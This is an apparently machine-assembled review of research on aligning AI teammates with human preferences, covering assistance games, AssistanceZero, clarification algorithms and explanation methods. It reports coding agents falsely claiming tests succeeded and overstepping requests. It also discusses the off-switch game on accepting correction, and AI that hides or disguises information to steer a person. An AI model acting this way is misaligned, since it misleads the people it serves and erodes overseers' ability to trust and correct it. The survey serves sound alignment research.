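# Explanation and collaboration as ways to align AI teammates with human preferences

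## What a human-AI team is and how its success is measured

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI system whose joint actions or judgements produce a single result. Examples include a doctor consulting a language model about a diagnosis and a programmer working with a coding agent, an AI program that edits files and runs commands by itself. Aligning the AI in such a team means making it behave as its human partner wants. Researchers have tried to do this through collaboration, in which the AI learns its partner's preferences as they work together, and through explanation, in which the AI tells its partner what it is doing or why it recommends an answer.

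The programmer's case shows why a team might need both. A developer asks a coding agent to add pagination to a web page, meaning separate pages that a reader can click through, and the agent builds an infinite scroll. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took this example from the logs of 20,574 real coding sessions. A language model picked out 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or complained about it. In 27% of these, the agent had acted on a misreading of the request. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left something important unsaid, and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess.

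The person may not know what the AI is doing or when it has gone wrong. In 23% of the episodes the agent misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a test or an upload had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had not. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who had to send a screenshot to show that a supposedly successful fix had left the feature broken. Another user asked for a change to a README file, a project's introductory document, and saw the agent start running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

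Tang and colleagues could count only the failures that a developer noticed and wrote about. Their 23% figure for misreporting therefore leaves out false reports of success that nobody checked, and the true rate is probably higher. The most frequent complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent broke a rule the developer had stated outright, which learning what the person wants will not fix by itself.

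### Advice and joint action

In an AI-advised decision, the AI recommends an answer and the person makes the final choice. For example, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions unaided and then with a language model's help. Such teams are easy to score because the exchange is short and each question has a correct answer.

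Joint action over many steps is more complicated because each partner's actions change the situation the other faces, and what counts as a good outcome may depend on the person's priorities. Coding sessions are one example. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) studies another, in which an AI agent and up to two collaborators analyse archaeological data in a shared workspace. Language models played the human collaborators. Many experiments use the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to coordinate to deliver soup.

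*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 54 experiments by how far team members depend on each other, whether they could swap roles, who leads and who communicates with whom. The largest group, with 18 experiments, pairs one person with an AI assistant. In one of these, the person estimates a house price, sees the AI's estimate and settles on a final figure. Another 11 experiments have three or more specialists work at the same time, such as an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer on a reconnaissance flight. In six more, a person and an AI pass work back and forth on a job that neither can finish alone, as in the game Overcooked. The two smallest groups contain teams whose members could swap roles, such as a person and an AI who both try to score in the car-football game Rocket League.

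Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one type to another. This seems reasonable, because a cook who shares a kitchen with an AI must constantly predict its next move, while someone who accepts or adjusts an AI's house price never has to.

### What the partners need to know about each other

A game devised by Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, makes the vocabulary concrete. A human commander directs three robot scouts across an unknown map. The scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more ground or collect gold, and they cannot do all of it at once. At the start the commander alone receives four percentages, adding up to 100, that fix how much each goal counts. These weights are the commander's *value function*. If time weighs more than gold, the scouts should walk past some of the gold. (Reinforcement-learning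 researchers usually give the term another meaning, the reward that an agent can expect from a given state onwards; Yuan and colleagues mean only the weights.)

A *policy* is the rule by which an AI chooses its action in each situation. Most current systems store their policy in a vast number of numerical parameters that nobody can read, but a policy can also be written in a form people can read. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes an early version of a policy for Overcooked in which an empty-handed cook always fetches a dish when a soup is ready, even if another pot still has room. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) presents policies as decision trees, in which each branching point tests a feature of the situation and each leaf lists the possible actions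 with their probabilities.

A *mental model* is one partner's beliefs about the other's value function and policy. It includes what the person thinks the AI knows, is aiming for and will do next, or what the AI has inferred about the person. In the scout game, the robots estimate the commander's weights, and the commander estimates what the robots have inferred. Either estimate can be wrong, and a commander who wrongly believes that the scouts understand the mission will stop correcting them too early.

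Building such a picture takes *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what another agent believes and wants and reason from that. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, scored people's prompts to a language model for signs of this ability. Those who scored higher worked better with the AI but did no better on problems they solved alone. The term can mislead when applied to machines. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) points out that people credit AI systems with mental states the systems lack, while the systems build statistical models that predict human behaviour. Teamwork depends in practice on whether those predictions are good enough to act on.

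Explanations are one means of correcting a mental model, and the word covers quite different things:

- Highlighted features mark the parts of the input that counted most, such as regions of a scan or words in a review.
- A written rationale argues, after the AI has answered, that the answer is right.
- A reasoning trace is the text that a language model produces on the way to its answer.
- Arguments for and against give the case on both sides of the AI's answer.
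- A statement of current goals tells the person which priorities the AI is working from.
- A readable policy shows the rule by which the AI acts.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output. A readable policy is faithful as long as the AI really runs on it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) stress in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that fluent text may not be faithful. This applies to both reasoning traces and rationales that a model writes afterwards.

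### Scoring the team

Researchers compare a team's result with two baselines, the person alone and the AI alone. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone, and *complementary performance* means that it does better than both. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition for complementary performance as L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}, where L is the error over a set of cases. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools 420 papers on generative AI. On average, teams achieved augmentation but not complementary performance, doing 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

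A team can meet one standard and miss the other. Suppose a person judging 100 cases alone gets 70 right, the AI gets 80 right, and there are 10 cases that both get wrong. Then both are right on 60 cases, only the AI on 20, and only the person on 10. Now suppose they work together and the person makes the final decisions.

| Who is right alone | Cases | Team is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
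| Only the AI | 20 | 13 |
| Only the person | 10 | 5 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

The team's score of 78 shows augmentation, because the person alone scored 70, but not complementary performance, because the AI alone scored 80. Picking the right partner every time would have given 90. The 12-point shortfall comes entirely from the 30 cases where exactly one partner was right. The person corrected 5 of the AI's wrong answers but replaced 7 of its right answers with wrong ones, so the team scored 80 + 5 − 7 = 78.

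*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that this subtraction is the general rule. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never departs from an answer they share, the team achieves complementary performance exactly when the person's good overrides outnumber the bad ones. The paper's clinical data include a close parallel to the invented case. Radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% after seeing the answers of a simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time. Both partners were initially wrong on only 83 of 1,548 readings, so a team that always chose the right answer when either partner had it would have been right about 95% of the time.

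Campagner and colleagues attribute failures like this to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee readings fit that account poorly, because the radiologists seem to have given the AI's answers too little weight. When the radiologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the radiologist ended with the correct answer in only 46 of 284 readings.

The ceiling of 90 in the invented example holds only if the team has to choose between its members' first answers. Ferrario and colleagues note that partners who exchange information can reach an answer that neither had proposed. They also identify limitations of complementary performance. It is a relative measure, so two poor judges can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It can't be computed until the correct answers are known, and it ignores the time and effort the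 gain required.

### Scoring reliance

Total scores do not show how a person used the AI's advice, so researchers measure reliance. *Overreliance* is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right, and *calibrated reliance*, which many papers call appropriate reliance, is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes all three from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a person may have to use a system they distrust.

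Raees and Papangelis found three competing ways to score the same behaviour. The traditional method uses only the AI's answer and the final answer. In the invented team, the AI was wrong 20 times and the final answer was wrong in 15 of those cases, so overreliance is 75%. A newer method also records the person's initial answer and drops the cases in which the person and the AI both started out wrong, because the AI did not mislead the person there. That leaves 5 errors in 10 cases, or 50%. Underreliance is 7 in 80 by the traditional method and 7 in 20 by the newer one. A third method keeps every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, and labels each outcome as beneficial or detrimental.

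The physicians mentioned above are an example of the newer method applied to a current language model. They adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong, though the second figure is quite uncertain (51% to 78%). Because they erred in both directions at about the same rate, advising them to trust the model more, or less, would have reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

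These scores are all hard to apply to a coding session, where there may be no single answer to accept or reject. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a broader definition of overreliance that includes inappropriately handing a decision to an AI, which better describes what can go wrong in joint action.

### The trouble with "synergy"

Many papers report their results as synergy, but they don't all use the word for the same comparison. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a study of teams made up only of AI agents, uses both a weak and a strong version of synergy. Here is how the invented team, with its score of 78, does under each usage.

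| Source | Baseline for synergy | Team at 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Better partner alone (80) | 2 points short |
| Kotalwar and colleagues | AI alone (80) | 2 points short |
| Riedl and Weidmann, headline figures | Person alone (70) | 8 points ahead |
| *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, weak | Average member (75) | 3 points ahead |
| *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, strong | Best member (80) | 2 points short |

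The top two rows agree only because the AI is the stronger partner in this case. Riedl and Weidmann also use a stricter definition: a gain that neither partner's own contribution explains. They look for it partly in questions that the AI could not solve alone. Readers should check which baseline each paper uses for the word before comparing them.

### Proposals and disputes

Four proposals address the two problems that the developer ran into. The first would have the AI learn its partner's goals by working alongside them in an assistance game, a model in which a person and an AI share one goal that only the person knows at the start. In the second, the AI explains its current guess at the goals and the person corrects it. The third is more direct and lets people read the AI's policy and edit it themselves. The fourth, for AI-advised decisions, would have the AI give reasons that a person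 can check, so that they can catch a bad recommendation before acting on it.

Researchers disagree about whether explanations improve team performance at all, and some worry that explanations from language models persuade people without informing them. They also disagree about whether a person and an AI do better by discussing a task or dividing it between them, and about whether the AI should serve its partner's preferences or the team's results when the two conflict.

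## The case for learning a partner's goals by working together

People often cannot fully describe what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. The developer who asked for pagination and got an infinite scroll had a milder version of the same problem.

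They propose that an AI should pursue whatever its partner wants instead of a fixed purpose. The AI starts out unsure of its partner's goal and treats what the partner does as evidence. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, discussed below, add that such an AI gains nothing by deceiving its partner into approving, because its score depends on the partner's real goal.

### Learning by watching

The idea grew out of *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that does well under a given reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes. The inverse method searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. For example, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning can infer that this person values coffee.

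Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with relying on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a person's goals by watching them act. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee might learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of helping the person get what they want. The harder problem is that the method assumes people act as they would if nobody were learning from them. Someone making coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare supplies are or what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. The robot would learn more if the person stopped to explain these things and it could ask about them.

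### The assistance game

To allow for teaching and asking, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the person and the AI as two players with one shared reward. Their name for the model was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and most researchers now call it an *assistance game*. It consists of:

- S, the set of possible states of the world;
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
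- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that state s′ follows when the two act in state s;
- Θ, the set of possible goals, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive if the goal is θ;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of each starting state and goal, which both players know;
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, only the person learns θ, which in the scout game would be the commander's four percentages. At each step, each player sees the state, chooses an action, and sees what the other did. Their total discounted reward measures how well they do.

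Because the AI can earn more of the shared reward once it knows the goal, the person has reason to teach and the AI has reason to learn, though the rules require neither. An example from the same paper shows how far this incentive can change a person's behaviour. The person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples.

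Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples, and assumes the person is simply maximising value, can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

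### Why an uncertain AI asks, waits and accepts correction

Suppose an AI is helping someone build a wall in a block game. It considers two heights, low and high, equally likely, and builds high. The person then breaks a block in the top row. Suppose a person who wants a low wall would do this with probability 0.8, and one who wants a high wall would do it, perhaps by accident, with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

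P(low | break) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

The AI should now take down the rest of the top row without waiting for the person to break every block. If it had been completely certain at the start that the wall should be high, the same calculation would have left it just as certain, and it would have put the block back.

Uncertainty also gives an AI a reason to check before it acts. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the person decide. Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Announcing the plan is worth 6 on average, because a person who knows what they want will allow it only when it benefits them.

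The advantage shrinks as the robot grows more confident or the person less reliable. If the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good and the person decides wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth 7.5 and acting at once is worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this result with the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But the result also means that an AI's willingness to accept correction depends on its estimate of its partner's competence, and that estimate can be wrong.

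Waiting and asking both take up the person's time. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built REVOIR, an algorithm that takes this time into account when a language-model agent decides whether to ask a question. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each question the agent could ask, REVOIR simulates the user's answers, estimates how much they would improve the agent's next action, and subtracts a penalty for the exchange. The agent asks only if this makes asking better than acting now. If the user can correct the agent afterwards, the value of acting now includes what the agent would learn from the correction.

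The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. In a separate question-answering test with a small model, where users could correct the answers, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Language models played all the users, and real people may not answer as helpfully.

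### AssistanceZero

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) was an early paper on a variant of assistance games. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, one of its co-authors concluded that assistance games never caught on, mainly because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. The AI has to plan over every goal its partner might have and every way its beliefs might change. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation needed for an exact solution by an exponential factor, but researchers could still solve only small games, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

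In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) raised the number of possible goals to more than 10^400. In their version of the block-building game Minecraft, the person sees the blueprint of a house but the assistant does not. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The pair gains a point for correctly placing or removing a block and loses a point for doing so incorrectly.

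The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built none of the house, and the best of many adjusted versions built 7% of it. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly places wrong blocks and loses points, so this one learned to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible sequences of moves. That search needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns, and here both depend on a goal the assistant can't see. So a neural network looks at the game so far and makes four predictions:

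- which actions look promising;
- how much reward the rest of the game will bring;
- which type of block belongs at each place in the grid;
- what the person will do next.

The search uses the predicted blocks to score each possible move and the predicted human actions to simulate what happens next. After a batch of practice games, the training program compares the predictions with the real blueprints and the simulated person's moves, then adjusts the network. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. A version without memory of earlier moves contributed nothing, which suggests that the assistant works out the goal from what its partner has done.

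Laidlaw and colleagues then switched to a more realistic simulated person and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on common ways of training language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. The other was also trained to imitate a human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by assistant |
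|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when someone corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others like them, as in the wall example.

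This is good evidence that an AI can learn a complicated goal from its partner's actions, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat the usual training methods. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of a human assistant, and the study did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots, because it was hard to adapt to the game. Minecraft also provides an exact score for every block, which few real tasks do.

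### Algorithms with guarantees

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it will find a good way of working together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a simpler game that a person and an AI play many times. In each round, the person acts on a preference that the AI never sees, the AI sees the action and responds, and both see the reward.

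The person's algorithm finds the pair of policies that would have done best on past preferences and plays the human half. It changes its plan only rarely so that the AI can keep up. The AI keeps a separate record for each human action and learns from the rewards how best to respond to it. Over time, the team's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

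The total shortfall from that 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human communicate a new policy to the AI through a sequence of actions, the total grows only as √T, and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

The guarantee covers a finite set of actions and preferences that do not change in response to what the AI does. It also requires the person to follow an algorithm, which is a greater restriction. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore show that two well-designed programs can learn to cooperate in this way, but not that an AI can do so with a person who behaves as people usually do.

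### When the AI misjudges the person

All of these methods rely on a model of how people act on their goals. In the wall example, that model was the pair of probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. If the player is clumsy and would break a block with probability 0.6 even when the wall should be high, the correct probability of "low" after one broken block is only 0.57. An AI that still assumes 0.1 will calculate 0.89 and tear down a row the person wanted.

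Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight models of the person to test how much the choice of model matters. Two of the models chose actions purely to maximise reward, and they finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with these two did worst when paired with the other models. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of five real players, recorded over 18 sessions. One of these models finished 44% of a house in five minutes.

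People may also still be learning what they like. The simulated people in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* learned the value of several options only by trying them. An assistant that ignored this and treated their choices as near-perfect evidence of their preferences could leave them worse off than no assistant. An assistant with a correct model of how they learned helped them.

One response is to have the AI learn about the person's limitations along with their goals. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant estimates the limits of its partner's memory and decides which past observation to remind them of. This can't remove the problem entirely. According to the retrospective on the bandit paper, behaviour alone does not show whether a person is acting on a preference, a bias or a mixture of the two. The AI therefore always needs some assumption about how people err, though data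 from real people can improve that assumption.

### When the real goal is not on the list

Suppose the person broke the block to make a window. Since the AI considers only low and high walls, its belief in "low" still rises to 0.89, and it removes the whole row. More evidence of the same kind would make it more confident in the wrong answer. The same retrospective argues that people's true preferences almost certainly lie outside any set of rewards a designer writes down.

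Minecraft avoids the difficulty because any house that fits in the grid counts as a possible goal. For tasks that can't be laid out on a grid, REVOIR has a language model propose new goals in words during the conversation, so the list of possible goals can keep growing. This seems the most promising answer so far, although it works only if the language model proposes what the partner wants, such as windows.

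Another safeguard is for the AI to hold back when its partner's actions make little sense under any goal it is considering. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) notes that a robot in this position would typically lose confidence and not act. This safeguard would not have saved the wall, because breaking a block is what someone who wants a low wall would do.

An AI can also misread its partner even when the true goal is among the goals it is considering. In one puzzle with locked doors from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), the system's guesses about the goal were inaccurate, and an assistant that chose the best action on average across the possible goals failed to help. An assistant that picked a goal at random, in proportion to its estimated probability, sometimes succeeded.

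### When a correction could mean two things

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also describe a case in which the person cannot correct the robot at all. Two blocks are stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

A person who wants shape A has to start with a side block, but someone who wants B might do the same. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone expects a person who wants A to always place a side block, and a person who wants B to do so half the time. If the robot initially gives A a probability of b, seeing a side block raises it to 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of 0.25 rises only to 0.4, so the robot still considers B more likely and puts the last block on top. Placing the first block on top would also have led to B. Whenever b is below one third, the person can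 do nothing to get A.

The robot can solve this problem by assuming that people choose their actions partly as signals. Someone who wanted B would have put a block on top, since that fits only B. A side block must therefore mean A, whatever the robot believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives the best possible joint result in games where every goal has its own signal and sending it does not reduce the reward.

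The proof assumes a perfectly rational person who expects the robot to reason this way. Someone who wanted B and placed a side block without thinking about it would end up with A. The authors reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. They checked the method by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

### When a helpful AI hides things

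The problems so far arise when an AI misunderstands its partner. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an AI with exactly the right goal can have reason to interfere with what its partner sees. They extend the assistance game so that each player may see only part of the world, and find three reasons for such interference.

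An AI may hide information from a person because it has no other way to pass on what it knows. In one example, a person lists the available versions of a software package and installs one. The AI knows which versions will work but can only remove entries from the list, so the best it can do is hide those that won't. If it could tell the person which versions work, it would not need to hide anything.

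The AI may also have reason to learn the person's preferences. For example, a person may be choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, when the AI will later need to know whether they prefer machines with graphics processors. The AI can find out by making one of the two look like it has a graphics processor and seeing which one the person chooses. This looks much more like deception, though the AI does it for the person's benefit. Here too, the incentive to do this disappears if the person can state the preference directly.

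The last reason an AI might withhold information is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The AI can show the person a manual with the exact values or a summary that identifies only the better option. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of human error in which people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. Under one setting of that model, the person earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the person sometimes learns from the manual that the choice hardly matters and then takes less care over it. Neither side has private information here, so better communication would not remove the AI's incentive to withhold the exact values.

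According to Emmons and colleagues, a person who knows the AI's policy can allow for what it hides and still estimate probabilities accurately. In the software example, someone who knows that the AI removes only the versions that won't work learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. But this requires knowing the policy, which is difficult with most current systems.

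## The case for explanation in both directions

An AI that is learning its partner's goals can also tell the partner what it has inferred so far. If the coding agent had said that it took "pagination" to mean an infinite scroll, the developer could have corrected it before it wrote any code. Sanneman and Shah (2021) claim more generally in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people who can see where an AI misunderstands their goals will teach it more efficiently, so the team will improve faster.

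If an AI doesn't explain what it has learned, its teacher has to guess from how it behaves. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who shows a robot arm how to fit one leg to a chair and expects it to add the others. Watching the robot work reveals only part of what it has learned, so the person can't tell whether it has learned to insert a leg properly or will break the next one.

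The claim holds only if an explanation gives the person a more accurate picture of the AI's estimate and that picture improves the person's feedback. Experiments have mostly confirmed that explanations make the picture more accurate, but it is less clear that the more accurate picture is what improves the feedback.

### Correcting the person's model

Research on explaining plans started from a different mismatch, in which the AI is right about the task and the person is missing some facts. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) criticised earlier systems for justifying a plan only in terms of the AI's model of the task. A plan that is best in the AI's model can look foolish to someone with a different model. The paper proposed *model reconciliation*, in which the AI tells the person the facts that would make the plan look best to them too.

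Suppose a hospital robot takes a six-minute route to the pharmacy, and the nurse who sent it knows a four-minute one. The robot knows that the corridor on the shorter route is closed and that a store room has moved, but the nurse knows neither. Once the robot mentions the closed corridor, the nurse can see that the longer route is the best one. The robot doesn't mention the store room because its move doesn't affect the route.

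Let M_R be the robot's model, M_H the person's idea of that model, and π* the best plan in M_R. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) formally defines an explanation as a set of changes to M_H that makes π* the best plan there as well. The robot finds one by searching through the facts it could tell the person.

Chakraborti and colleagues chose the smallest set of changes that works. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that there may be several such sets, and people don't value them equally. If the corridor has both a wet floor and a locked door, either fact explains the detour, but a nurse with a key would want to hear about the floor.

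Model reconciliation leaves the AI's own model unchanged. That is fine when the robot takes a detour because a corridor is closed, but suppose it took the long route because it wrongly believed that the nurse wanted it to keep away from patients. The nurse could learn the reason for the detour but could not use this method to correct the robot's belief. Yuan and colleagues object that earlier explanation systems in general change the person's understanding while leaving the machine's decision model fixed.

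### Transparent value alignment

In *transparent value alignment* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023; Sanneman, doctoral thesis, 2023), the AI infers a person's goals from their interaction and explains what it has inferred, and the person uses the explanation to decide what to teach next. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) organises user interface design around a similar loop, with one path from the AI to the person and another back.

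In her thesis, Sanneman also identified two separate components of agreement between a person and an AI, based on an experiment with human participants. *Feature alignment* is how closely the AI's list of goals and their weights match the person's. *Policy alignment* is how similarly the two would act, given the same goals and weights. A commander and a scout who both give saving time a weight of 70% agree about the goals but may still choose different routes.

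Her experiments on explanations found a trade-off, because direct and complete information about the AI's goals increased people's workload. Higher-level summaries of the goals were a promising compromise, though the right summary depended on the task and the user. The same trade-off appears in the scout experiment.

### The Scout Exploration Game

Yuan and colleagues built a full two-way system around the scout game introduced earlier. The scouts have to find a safe path across a grid of 20 by 20 tiles, from a base in the bottom right corner to the top left. Each tile stays hidden until a scout comes close to it. The commander cannot steer the scouts or tell them the weights of the four goals.

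A round of communication goes like this:

1. The scouts look at the tiles around them and update their picture of the map.
2. Each scout proposes a route, and in some versions of the game explains it.
3. The commander accepts or rejects each of the three proposals.
4. The scouts revise their shared estimate of the commander's weights.
5. A scout with an accepted route follows it as far as the map allows. A scout with a rejected route plans a new one using the revised weights, and sets off without asking again.

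The scouts could propose only once per round. Otherwise a commander could have kept rejecting routes until the right one came up, which would have amounted to controlling the scouts directly. Each round gave the scouts three yes-or-no answers, which allowed eight possible replies. A game lasted about 16 rounds, so the scouts had to work out four weights from roughly 48 answers.

### Why the scouts propose their best plan

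The scouts always propose the plan that scores best on their current estimate of the weights. If all three routes then ignore suspicious devices, and devices matter, the commander can see what the scouts have got wrong. A system that learns by asking questions usually picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Yuan and colleagues decided against this because the most informative proposal tends to be one the scouts are very unsure about, and a commander who keeps seeing such proposals may conclude that the scouts are unreliable or have misunderstood the mission.

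Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, had already studied this conflict with a robot that puts away dishes. The robot has learned that it should stack them but not how high above the table to carry them, so it shows the person two movements and asks which is better. The most informative pair might be a low movement that stacks the dishes and a high one that doesn't. The answer teaches the robot a lot about height, but the person wrongly concludes that the robot is still unsure whether to stack. A pair chosen only to show what the robot has learned would be two similar movements that both stack the dishes, and the answer would teach it almost nothing.

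In simulations, robots that chose questions only to reveal what they had learned did not learn much faster than robots that asked at random. When robots chose questions only to gain information, the simulated person understood what they had learned no better than with random questions. A mixture of the two did well on both counts. In the dishes example, the two movements in such a question would both end with a proper stack, but one would stay low throughout and the other would start high.

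Habibian and colleagues then tested the mixture with people. In one task, ten participants could stop answering questions whenever they thought the robot was ready to work alone. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, participants never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. With the mixture, they stopped after about six. In another task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants noticed this with the mixed questions but not with the informative ones.

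This supports Yuan and colleagues' worry about informative proposals, but it also suggests that always proposing the best plan has a drawback. The scouts' rule is close to the purely revealing kind, from which Habibian's simulated robots learned slowly. All the scouts in the experiment used the same rule, so the results can't show whether they would have learned faster by mixing revealing and informative proposals.

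### The literal meaning of an answer

The scouts learn from each answer in two steps. The simpler step takes an acceptance to mean that the route serves the commander's goals. The scouts keep an estimate θ of the four weights and compare f(τ), the results they expect on each goal from team plans that include the proposed route τ, with f(¬τ), the results they expect from plans that leave it out. The probability that the commander accepts is

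P(accept) = exp(β₁ θ·f(τ)) / [exp(β₁ θ·f(τ)) + exp(β₁ θ·f(¬τ))]

Here θ·f(τ) is the sum of the results, each multiplied by its weight. β₁ sets how sharply the commander is assumed to distinguish good routes from bad ones, and if it were zero, the commander's answers would be random.

If d stands for the difference f(τ) − f(¬τ), the rule for changing the weights after an answer comes down to

θ ← θ + η β₁ (m − P(accept)) d

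where m is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and η is the step size. An answer that the scouts expected barely moves the weights, while a surprising one moves them a lot. The scouts then replace the result with the nearest set of weights that has no negative numbers and adds up to 1.

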